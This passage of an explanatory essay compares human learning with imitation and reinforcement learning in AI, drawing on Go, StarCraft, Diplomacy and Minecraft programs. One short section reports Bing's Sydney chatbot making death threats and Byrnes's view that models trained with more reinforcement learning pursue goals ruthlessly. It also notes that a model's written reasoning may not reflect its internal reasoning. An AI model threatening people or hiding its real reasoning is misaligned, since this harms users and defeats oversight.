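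Even if the story is accurate, it is not obvious which part of a learning system emotions correspond to. In reinforcement learning, the reward function determines what counts as good, and the value function predicts future reward. A chess program is given the rule that checkmate wins, but has to learn that losing a queen is usually bad. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) attributes the reward function to evolution and locates it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. This function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, for example. On this view, people are born with the reward function and learn most of the value function. In Sutskever's version, evolution also fixes how feelings influence the value estimates.

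Either version could fit into a genome, since a few general signals take up much less space than a list of connections. Sutskever thinks emotions are simple enough that people might one day map them out completely. He thinks most of them evolved in our mammal ancestors, with a little adjustment later, and that they still work in today's very different world because they are simple. But they can also mislead people, as hunger does, if it counts as an emotion, where food is plentiful.

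According to the Forum post, emotions are not simple, as the differences between jealousy and envy, or shame and guilt, show. But the number of feelings people can tell apart does not show how much evolution had to specify, because a small set of inherited signals could produce many different feelings once a person has learned what to be ashamed of and whom to envy.

Sutskever thought a model might get something like this from text if pretraining were good enough at extracting everything the text contains. Byrnes suggests that some of it does get through, noting that a base model may well continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. This is not yet a goal, but once a model can use tools, the same expectation about what comes next can turn into an action that pursues one. In his account, the model picks up human-like desires and habits because they underlie the human behaviour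 it learns to reproduce.

He also cites Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in 2023, which made death threats. Byrnes says it was trained only by imitation, with no reinforcement learning. He calls it clearly misaligned but says its craziness had a very human flavour, unlike the ruthless pursuit of a goal he now sees in models with more reinforcement learning. This informal comparison covers a few systems and concerns how they behave, not whether they have a working value function.

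The patient's case is a reason not to read too much into such behaviour. He could still talk well, and presumably could have explained why a person might prefer warm socks in winter, but he could not choose a pair. A model that writes convincingly about regret has shown an ability the patient kept. To show that it also had the ability he lost, it would have to sense how a long task is going and use that to change course, giving up on a bad plan before the final result comes in.

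It is also unclear how much of the human advantage a value function could explain. Sutskever said that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly, and he called models' poor generalisation the more fundamental problem. If he is right on both points, built-in emotions might help explain why a teenager learns to drive in so few hours, but not why the skill carries over to a different car, a different town or snowy roads.

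### Whether people learn by imitation

The three cases also bear on the disagreement between Sutton and Patel, because each involves a learner who has other people to watch. When Patel remarked that children begin by imitating, Sutton answered "No, of course not", in the interview that Patel published as *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. Sutton's specific argument is that an infant may want to make the same sound as its mother, but it is never given the muscle movements that produce the sound and has to find them by trying.

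Sutton said that psychologists recognise basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation. He claimed that supervised learning, in which the learner gets examples of the correct output, does not happen in nature. When Patel mentioned school, Sutton withdrew the word "never" but maintained that formal schooling was an exception on which nobody should base a theory. He prefers to study what people share with other animals. He thinks that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "a small veneer on the surface".

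Patel objected that no squirrel has gone to the moon or made a semiconductor, and that these are the abilities AI developers want to reproduce. He used Henrich's seal hunt as an example of how people acquire them. The hunter has to make the bait, find the seal, kill it and prepare the meat without poisoning anyone, and a culture takes many generations to discover a method that works.

Sutton and Patel disagree less about how hunters learn than about how much learning from other people matters. Sutton called it a small addition to trial and error, while Patel considers it most of what makes people worth imitating. A child's first steps support Sutton's emphasis, and the seal hunt supports Patel's. Language lies somewhere in between, since children discover for themselves how to move their tongues but learn words from other people.

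Karpathy's example of a parent guiding a child's hand with a spoon shows how pretraining differs from most human learning. A child who watches someone eat must still work out how to move its own arm, but when a parent moves the child's hand, the child is given the action itself. People rarely learn this way, whereas a model does so at every token of pretraining, because the next token in the text is also the one the model should have produced.

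When the next letter in a training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" in the same place. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour. A person's brain cannot do this directly. When someone watches another person, their brain predicts sights and sounds, but when they act, it sends commands to their own arms and mouth, and there is no simple way to translate one into the other. A language model doesn't need this translation because its input and output use the same tokens.

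Byrnes argues that people imitate others because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward, whether or not they are conscious of it. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire starts doing it, and less likely if someone you despise does. A base model has no such preference. It learns to continue the sentences of admired and despised writers in the same way, and which of them it sounds like depends on the text it is given.

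Byrnes illustrates the difference with a man called Ahmed, who is standing in a queue. An observer learns that people can stand there, and that those who do get ice cream after a few minutes. This gives the observer no reason to join unless they already like ice cream. Most people also have social instincts that make them want to fit in, so the sight of others queuing also makes them want to join. Byrnes thinks these instincts evolved as part of the human reward function.

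If he is right, Sutton and Patel could both be right about most of what they said. People can depend on imitation even if it isn't a basic learning process, because reward can make them want to copy, and trial and error can then teach them how. But pretraining would then reproduce the results of human copying without the motive to copy or the practice.

Byrnes thinks that most of what language models can do comes from this direct kind of imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he put the share at 99 per cent and offered some partly invented figures to show what he meant. A model with random weights might write a correct answer to a hard proof question with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1 per cent, training on human or AI judgements to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers to 30 per cent. Counting how many times the probability doubles gives

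pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 doublings

everything afterwards: log₂(0.3 ÷ 10⁻³) ≈ 8 doublings.

By these figures, pretraining accounts for about 95 per cent of the doublings, but that share depends heavily on the length of the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each further token in the answer makes a random success 50,000 times less likely, which adds almost 16 doublings. A long enough proof would bring pretraining's share arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, even if the later training was what made the model useful.

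Byrnes repeated the claim in July 2026, after companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. He does not dispute that this training matters, and says the difference between succeeding 0.1 per cent and 90 per cent of the time is a big deal in practice. One of his reasons for still crediting imitation is that models' written reasoning remains largely readable. Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and generally ignores how the reasoning reads, so if it were the main source of models' abilities, he would expect the text to have drifted much further from ordinary language. A reader objected that a model may reason in new ways internally and still write its notes in English, as mathematicians do. Byrnes agreed that this was possible, and said he was ruling out only a total transformation.

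Another reader argued that the quantity of information is the wrong measure. A fact such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for takes up room in a model, while a general method of reasoning might take up very little and matter far more. Byrnes accepted much of this but replied that pretraining supplies goals and habits as well as facts. The reader's objection is strong, and it applies to people too. By volume, most of what an adult knows came from other people and only a tiny part from evolution, but the adult could not have learned the rest without that part.

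In the discussion of his post, Byrnes says that language models take in all the ideas that people have painstakingly built up, and that reinforcement learning then makes slight adjustments at the end. That resembles Henrich's account of culture more than evolution. Like the model, the young hunter receives a method that earlier generations worked out, but he was born with eyes, hunger and a wish to belong, and on his first trip alone he finds out whether he has learned to catch a seal.

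## Go, where dropping human games gave the stronger player

Researchers have trained Go programs both with and without human examples to copy, a comparison nobody can make by raising children. The Google laboratory DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games before having it play against itself. In 2017 it trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, without human games, and the new program beat every earlier version. This result is Sutton's main evidence. He told Patel that AlphaZero, the more general program that followed, was an improvement because it "did not use human knowledge but just went from experience".

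Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, ways to play. No computer can search them all, so a program needs a way to pick out the few moves worth considering and a way to judge a position without playing it to the end.

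### How AlphaGo learned

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, on about 28 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet Go server. Training raised the probability of the move the human played, just as pretraining raises the probability of the token a person wrote. After three weeks on 50 graphics processors, the network predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result.

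A copy of this network then trained by self-play, playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After one day and 1.28 million games, the copy beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 per cent against Pachi.

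AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When it was trained on the human games, it memorised their results, and its error on new games was about twice its error on the training set. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so 160,000 human games supply only 160,000 separate results. The researchers then used the self-play network to generate 30 million games and trained the value network on one position from each, which almost eliminated the memorising.

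During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × P × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move),

where P is the probability from the policy network and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. If two moves keep giving equal results and the network rates one at 0.4 and the other at 0.1, the first gets about four times as many visits. A move that turns out well gets more. When the search reaches a new position, the value network judges it, and a much faster and cruder policy plays the game out to the end as a second opinion. AlphaGo averages the two and updates every move on the path. Finally it plays the move it has visited most.

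The human-trained policy worked better inside this search than the stronger self-play policy. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on one. But the network built on self-play was better at judging positions. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and in March 2016 a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

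### What AlphaGo Zero left out

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, which they built without the human games and most of the prepared information about the board. AlphaGo's input had included, for example, whether a move would work as a ladder, a chain of captures that can run across the board. AlphaGo Zero's input was only the stones, their recent history and whose turn it was. They also dropped the quick games played out to the end, and merged the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs, p for the moves and v for the expected winner.

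Training started from random weights. In every position the program ran 1,600 simulations of tree search, guided by the current network, and converted the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. These were usually better than p because the search had looked ahead. The program chose its moves from π and played both sides until the game ended and the rules determined the winner, z, which is +1 or −1 for the player whose turn it was. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

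(z − v)² − Σ π(move) × log p(move),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term corrects the forecast of the winner, and the second moves the network's choices towards those of the search. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to train on.

The second term has the same form as the pretraining formula, except that the moves to copy come from the program's own search instead of from a person. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned at every move by a kind of imitation of a stronger version of itself. Because the search supplied a target for each move, the program also did not have to rely on a single grade for a long series of steps.

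At the start, p and v are noise and the search adds very little. But even random games end with a winner, so the network can begin to learn which nearly finished boards are winning ones. The search can then steer towards those boards, and the network can learn to judge earlier positions. To keep progress steady, the program tested new versions in 400 games against the current best one and adopted a version only if it won more than 55 per cent.

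After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and of which groups of stones survive. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favor some previously unknown ones. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although they are among the first things people learn. Starting from human games would presumably have saved some time there.

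### Games, hours and ratings

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it played 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same conditions as that match, and won them all. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised processors, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

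Training used far more hardware than playing a match. At 0.4 seconds a move and 150 moves a game, the 4.9 million training games would take more than nine years if played one after another. To finish in about three days, the team must have run about 1,100 games at a time. A person playing ten games a day would need about 1,300 years to play that many.

The second run used a larger network, 40 days and 29 million games. An internal tournament, with five seconds a move, gave these ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games:

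| Program | Started from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | no | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network, without search | no | 3,055 |

In a separate match with two hours a side, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Much of its strength came from looking ahead, since the network alone (last row) would lose almost every game to the full program.

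### The same kind of network, trained on human games

To compare the two sources of training directly, the researchers trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on the amateur games, using almost the same formula. The one important change was that π gave all its weight to the move the person had played. They then tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

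The human-trained network picked the professional's move 54.3 per cent of the time and the self-taught one 49.0 per cent. Yet the self-taught player was much stronger overall and was beating the other within its first 24 hours of training. It was also better at forecasting who would win the professional games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207, according to the paper's table of results. (A sentence in the main text gives the advantage to the human-trained network.)

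This is the clearest support in the Go work for Sutton's distinction between knowing what a person would do and knowing what will happen. A network can get better at matching strong players' moves without learning which of those moves win. But the losing network never trained by playing against itself, so it corresponds to a base model, and neither Karpathy nor Patel proposes stopping at that stage.

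### Chess and shogi

In December 2017 DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with many more possible positions. Its program, AlphaZero, used one design for both games and Go. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading chess program, but was still stronger. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it also slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go, even though, unlike that program, it did not use the fact that a Go board can be turned or reflected without changing the game.

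Sutton, who plays chess, admires how AlphaZero gives up pieces for a better position even when the benefit comes much later. He sees this line of work as a larger version of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which also used reinforcement learning.

Patel raised the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, was a general way of producing specialists. Each game needed its own training run, and no single network could play both chess and Go. Sutton replied that its makers had not set out to build one agent for all the games. Even if so, these programs give no evidence that learning from scratch can produce the broad ability that language models get from text.

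### What the human start cost

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, but much of its advantage came from changes other than dropping human games. When the researchers compared network designs on the same set of self-play games, AlphaGo Zero's newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around another 600. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was 1,446 points higher than AlphaGo Lee's. These figures come from different tests, so one cannot simply subtract them, but they suggest that better engineering accounts for most of the gap.

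AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm, search and network architecture as AlphaGo Zero. However, it started from human games and kept the hand-designed inputs and the quick games played out to the end. It was rated 327 Elo points below AlphaGo Zero, which predicts about 87 wins in 100 for AlphaGo Zero, close to the actual 89. Any of these three differences could have contributed to the gap, as could a difference in the length of training. The most informative experiment would have trained two copies of AlphaGo Zero in the same way, one from random weights and one from the human-trained network, but neither paper reports it.

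This evidence fits Patel's reply to Sutton. Patel points out that AlphaGo was already superhuman despite its human start, and concludes that human data is not necessarily harmful, just not much help once there is enough scale. Silver and colleagues had warned that human data may impose a ceiling on a system trained to copy it. AlphaGo Master beat the best human players 60–0, so any ceiling on it was well above their level. The Go results show that human games were unnecessary and may have done some harm, but not that a program that starts from them and then practises must stay near the human level.

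The project's history also counts against Sutton's view that researchers who begin with human knowledge get locked into it, since the same team abandoned human games within two years. The earlier Go programs NeuroGo and RLGO had already learned from self-play, but they had hand-built designs and much less computation, and reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo Lee started from human games, but the team had already begun retraining its value network on the program's own games in repeated rounds. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe this retraining as an initial step towards learning from nothing, so here starting from human games helped the researchers reach a method that didn't need them.

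### Why random play was enough

Karpathy's answer to Sutton is that Go is too simple and closed to stand for the real world. The rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero every legal move and the exact effect of each on the board. Its search depended on this, because it looked ahead by simulating moves. Nobody has such rules for how a customer will react to a letter or a seal to a hunter. MuZero later learned its own model of the game, so a program does not have to be given the rules in advance, but it still needs somewhere to practise.

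Losing a practice game of Go uses only a little electricity, and the next game starts from an empty board. A surgeon cannot learn by losing millions of patients, and in the Sutton interview Patel gave the example of a founder whose company may pay off once in ten years. Some real activities allow partial substitutes for real practice, such as a simulated car or a copy of a website, but their quality depends on the people who build them.

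A game of Go also has a definite winner. The scoring rules that people use are not well defined when a game stops before the territories are settled, so the researchers trained with a different rule that a computer can apply to any board. The essay *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025) lists digital assistants, self-driving cars and theorem-proving among problems with a fuzzy specification and a huge number of possible solutions, and argues that Go is hard in many of the same ways. The comparison is fair for the number of solutions, but the scoring rule gave AlphaGo Zero a clear result for every game. Legal briefs and advice usually have no such rule. Mathematics and programming come closest to having one, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a test.

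An opponent of equal strength removes the cold-start problem. When two players move at random, one of them still wins, so even the first game produces a reward. As the network improves, so does its opponent, and the games never become hopeless or too easy. A random network playing Lee Sedol would lose every game, and the results would not show which of its moves were better. Formal mathematics has perfect rules and certain results, and practice takes few resources, but a network with random weights will almost never prove a given theorem, because the theorem's difficulty does not adjust to the network's skill.

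Most tasks in the open world have no opponent, and those that involve other people usually involve more than two. Researchers have tested the many-player case with a version of Diplomacy that has no negotiation. In this board game, seven players compete for control of Europe. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned entirely from self-play and became superhuman when only two players took part. With all seven, how well a program did depended on how the others had been trained. A single DORA among programs trained on human games did no better than average, and a single human-trained program among copies of DORA lost by a wide margin.

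In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that no opponent can exploit is safe against everyone, so a program loses little by learning without human games. In Diplomacy, which has seven players, the right move depends on what the others are used to doing, and self-play can settle on habits that no human group shares. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) addresses this by adding a penalty for straying from imitated human play. Programs that search with this penalty predict people's moves at least as well as pure imitation does, and play much better. Here human games are useful even to a program that could start without them, because they contain information about the other players that it cannot get by playing against itself.

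## StarCraft and Minecraft, where learning from scratch was much harder

In Diplomacy, human games help a program anticipate how people will play. In StarCraft II and Minecraft, they solved a more basic problem, which was that a program acting at random hardly ever earns a reward.

StarCraft II is a war game for two players. Each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and trains units such as soldiers and aircraft, and a player who loses every building loses the game. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, and neither player can see everything the other is doing. StarCraft offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with about 250 moves in a Go position. There are about 10²⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible StarCraft games of just 1,000 actions, compared with about 10³⁶⁰ possible games of Go.

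Self-play also gives a beginner less to learn from in StarCraft than in Go. Two Go players who move at random still produce a winner, but if two StarCraft players click at random, presumably one will very rarely destroy all of the other's buildings, and a draw earns no reward.

### How AlphaStar used human games

In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league of human StarCraft players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how AlphaStar used human games throughout its training.

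The network first learned to imitate people by predicting each action in 971,000 recorded games from players in the top 22 per cent, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. The researchers then trained it further on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. Before any reinforcement learning, it ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the program for winning, but this made it hard to learn new strategies. A program that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, because building and using them well takes a precise sequence of thousands of steps. Random variation is very unlikely to produce that sequence, so the program would stop trying aircraft before it discovered how useful they could be.

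The researchers therefore penalised AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the human-trained network. A standard measure of this drift adds up, over all actions,

h × log(h ÷ p),

where h is the probability that the human-trained network gives an action and p is the probability that the current network gives it. Suppose the human-trained network would start on aircraft 5 per cent of the time. If the current network does so 2.5 per cent of the time, that action adds 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ 0.03 to the sum. If the probability falls to 0.01 per cent, it adds 0.05 × ln 500 ≈ 0.31. A penalty of this form makes it costly to stop doing something that people do.

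The researchers also took goals for AlphaStar from human games. From each recording, they extracted the first 20 buildings and units the player made and a summary of what the player used over the whole game. During reinforcement learning, they often gave AlphaStar one of these summaries and rewarded the system for staying close to it. AlphaStar might practise an early air attack in one game and a slow build-up in the next, regardless of which it would have chosen by itself.

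Even AlphaStar's training opponents relied on human play. StarCraft strategies can run in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the researchers trained a league of 12 agents, nine of which specialised in finding weaknesses in the others. They periodically reset these nine to the network trained on human games. After 44 days, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players.

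Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human games contributed by adding them one at a time in a smaller experiment:

| How the program used human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
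| The same, plus human strategies as goals | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts has a rating of 0, the game's "very easy" computer opponent has 418 and its "elite" one has 603. A lead of 400 points means winning about 84 per cent of games. The program that learned from scratch was well below the weakest opponent that comes with the game. In the same experiment, adding specialist opponents to the training raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824, about a fifth as much as using human games did.

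Reinforcement learning from the human start added only 84 points to imitation alone, but it added 464 with the penalty for departing from human play. Most of the gain therefore depended on staying close to human play throughout training. This makes AlphaStar's penalty more like the inherited rewards in Byrnes's account, which keep acting throughout an animal's life, than the inherited starting point in Karpathy's analogy.

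The experiment is not a fair test of what learning from scratch could eventually do. Each run lasted ten billion steps, on one map and with one of the game's three factions. At the training system's speed of 50,000 steps a second, that is a little over two days, compared with 44 for the full program. The researchers had also chosen the network's design for how well it learned from human games, and that design may not be the best for learning without them.

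OpenAI Five, which beat a team of professionals at the team game Dota 2, shows that self-play can work in a long and complicated video game. But its developers wrote its rewards and parts of its behaviour by hand and simplified some of the rules, so it too relied on people's knowledge of the game.

### Learning Minecraft from video

AlphaStar could copy people because StarCraft recordings include every action a player takes. Most games, and most work on a computer, leave only video at best. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tried to work around the missing record of actions in Minecraft, a game where the player explores a world made of blocks.

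Minecraft has no opponent and no winner, so researchers usually set the goal of finding a diamond. The player must cut logs from a tree, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone, make a stone pickaxe to dig iron ore, smelt the iron in a furnace and make an iron pickaxe to dig out the diamond. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions with the mouse and keyboard.

In Minecraft, a program learning from scratch struggles to get even its first log. A player facing a tree must hold down the attack button for 60 actions in a row. A program that presses it at random half the time has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance of doing this in any given run of 60 actions, or about one in 10¹⁸. At 20 actions a second, it would take 3.7 billion years on average to get one log. Karpathy's early web-page agent failed for the same kind of reason.

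Internet videos show Minecraft players cutting down trees but, unlike text, they don't contain the actions a model would copy, in this case the keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded their keys and mouse, then used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers the action from the video. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the model can also look at later frames. If a block breaks a moment later, the player was probably attacking it. The model got 90.6 per cent of key presses right in recordings it had not seen, and about 100 hours would have given most of the benefit.

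The researchers collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos, kept the 70,000 hours clean enough to use, and had the model label the actions in them. A larger network then learned to imitate these actions, using the same method as pretraining. It could chop trees, swim, hunt animals and make planks. But in an hour of play it made on average 0.19 crafting tables, which players need for most tools, while the contractors made 5.44.

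Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agents played about 1.3 million games of ten minutes each, or some 25 years of play. The result depended heavily on where they started:

| Start of reinforcement learning | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Sticks now and then, by breaking leaves, but never a reliable supply of logs |
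| Imitation of the web videos | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| The same, with extra imitation of videos about the start of a game | Iron pickaxes in over 80 per cent of games, diamonds in almost 20 per cent and diamond pickaxes in 2.5 per cent |
| The previous start, without a penalty for drifting from it | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

People with the same goal got the three items in the third row in 57, 15 and 12 per cent of games. The agent was better at getting an iron pickaxe but worse at the last step.

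The penalty, which Baker and colleagues adopted from work such as AlphaStar, made as much difference here as it had in StarCraft. They think the imitating network had learned some ability to smelt iron from the videos, although it never smelted any when it played. Reinforcement learning first rewards skills such as chopping wood, and this training can erase a later skill before the agent has a chance to use it. The penalty protects such skills until they start to earn rewards.

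### DreamerV3 and diamonds without human data

Seven months after *Video PreTraining*, a program called DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft with no human examples. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues published the final account in *Nature* as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). DreamerV3 also does well on more than 150 other tasks with the same settings.

DreamerV3 trains three networks. The first is a world model, which compresses each image into a short code. It uses that code and the agent's action to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game will continue. Training on the agent's stored play corrects the world model wherever its predictions differ from what happened, which meets Sutton's requirement for ground truth.

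A second network, the actor, chooses actions, and it learns entirely inside the world model. Training takes a moment from the stored play and lets the actor choose an action, then the world model predicts the outcome and the actor chooses again, for 16 steps. This is less than a second of Minecraft, so a third network, a value function, estimates the rewards that would come later. The target for learning is

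return now = reward now + 0.997 × [(1 − λ) × estimated value + λ × return one step later],

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far to trust the estimate over the simulated steps. The actor becomes likelier to choose actions that beat the value function's estimate, and a small bonus for varied choices keeps it exploring.

The world model eases the cold-start problem because it learns from every image, whether or not the agent has earned a reward. In the preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested which parts of this learning mattered on 14 tasks. Performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct the images and less on learning to predict rewards and values.

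The researchers trained ten copies of DreamerV3 on Minecraft for 100 million steps each, and every copy found at least one diamond. Three other reinforcement learning methods, also trained from scratch, found none. DreamerV3 was still unreliable, obtaining a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of its games by the end of training.

It is tempting to set this beside the almost 20 per cent from Video PreTraining, or to conclude that DreamerV3 did the same job without people. The two programs played under very different conditions:

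| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard, including dragging items around menus | A single list of actions, with crafting as one action |
| Breaking blocks | The normal rules, with the button held down | Altered, so that the agent need not hold a key down for long |
| Input | The screen image | A small image, plus counts of items carried, health and hunger |
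| Length of a game | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Final target | A diamond pickaxe | A diamond |
| Experience in reinforcement learning | About 14 billion frames | 100 million steps |
| Computation | 720 graphics processors for 9 days, for imitating the web videos | 1 newer graphics processor for 9 days |

Hafner and colleagues contrast DreamerV3's one processor with Video PreTraining's 720, but they say the 720 were used for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues report that figure for the imitation stage, so Video PreTraining used even more computation in total. Scientific American (2025) reported, citing Hafner, that DreamerV3 needs around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, but nine days is the training time. The agent played 64 games at once, and 100 million steps at 20 a second come to about 58 days of play, although the preprint gives about 100 days.

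The changes to the controls removed much of the cold-start problem by themselves. In DreamerV3's version of the game, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged 5.1 points from scratch, with one point for each of the 12 items leading to a diamond. With ordinary controls, Baker and colleagues' agent could not reliably get even the first item from scratch. DreamerV3's learning method also helped. It scored 9.1, while the best of the other methods scored 7.1 under the same conditions.

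The 12 rewards also contain human knowledge, because they mark out the route to the diamond. At a discount of 0.997 a step, a reward one minute away is worth less than 3 per cent of an immediate one. An agent rewarded only for the diamond would have to collect 11 earlier items with no sign of progress.

### Newer agents with different starting points

In September 2025 Hafner's group returned to human play with *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). They wanted to train an agent without any practice in the real game, because a robot, for example, could do damage if it learned by practising. Their program, Dreamer 4, used 2,541 hours of the contractors' recordings from Video PreTraining and played with a mouse and keyboard.

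Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players, and finally improved by reinforcement learning inside its own world model. The researchers again penalized the agent for straying from the policy it had learned by imitation. They also gave it tasks in order, from collecting wood to mining diamonds, so it didn't have to work out the sequence itself.

They compared it with agents that learned from the same recordings but started differently. The most relevant comparison used Gemma 3, a Google model that had pretrained on text and images:

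- Imitation from random weights did better than Video PreTraining's imitating agent, which had not gone through reinforcement learning and rarely got beyond making sticks.
- Imitation starting from Gemma 3 did better again, and made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of hour-long games.
- Imitation starting from the world model beat imitation starting from Gemma 3.
- Reinforcement learning inside the world model raised the iron pickaxe rate to 29 per cent, and the agent found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of games, or about seven in 1,000.

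General pretraining on text and images was a useful start even for a game played with a mouse. But a network that had learned to predict Minecraft itself was a better start, although Gemma 3 had trained on much more data with much more computation. This gives some support to Sutton's view that knowing what will happen differs from knowing what a person would say. The evidence comes from one game, and every agent in the comparison learned from human players, so it cannot show how an agent without any human data would have done.

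Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4 beat Video PreTraining's imitating agent with 100 times less data. That figure compares Dreamer 4's 2,541 hours of video with all 270,000 hours that Baker and colleagues collected. Video PreTraining's network trained on about 70,000 of those hours, which makes the ratio nearer 28. When the researchers supplied Dreamer 4 with recorded actions for only 100 of its 2,541 hours, its predictions of what an action would do achieved 85 to 100 per cent of the improvement that came from having all the actions rather than none, depending on the measure.

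*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, likens Dreamer 4's training to that of language models, which also pretrain on a large human dataset and then use reinforcement learning on what they generate. In a language model, one network both predicts text and acts by writing it. Dreamer 4 also uses one network for both, but it predicts the player's actions separately from the game's responses, and its predictions of the game's responses remain useful when the agent stops playing like a person.

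Language models can also contribute a plan. Voyager, another Minecraft agent, uses a language model to decide what to do and gets about as far along the route as DreamerV3. A language model can evidently learn the order of the steps from text about Minecraft. But Voyager acts through software written for Minecraft that turns instructions into movements, so it did not have to learn the 60 consecutive button presses needed to collect a log.

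### How far the need for human play has fallen

In these games, human data mainly replaced exploration. It brought agents to their first rewards, and the penalty kept them from dropping skills and strategies that would become useful only later. In Minecraft, a better learning method and easier controls eventually let agents find diamonds without human data, but none of these programs did so with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. The StarCraft ablation shows only how things stood in 2019, with a small training budget.

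Sutton can fairly point out that DreamerV3 is a general method and that it did without the human examples earlier researchers relied on. But its designers replaced part of what those examples had provided with a list of rewarded items and a simpler set of actions. They could do this because they already knew the route to a diamond and could change the game. A developer training an agent for office work often has no clear route to follow and can't change the software, though there may be plenty of records of people doing the job.

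Karpathy told Patel that he considers the years AI researchers spent training agents on games a misstep, because he couldn't see how games would lead to an AI that could do something like an accountant's work. But the games do give some measure of how much exploration learning from scratch takes. Each of the ten copies of DreamerV3 had 100 million steps to find a diamond in a version of Minecraft adapted to make learning easier. An experienced player reaches one in about 24,000 steps.

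## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and reinforcement learning on a pretrained model

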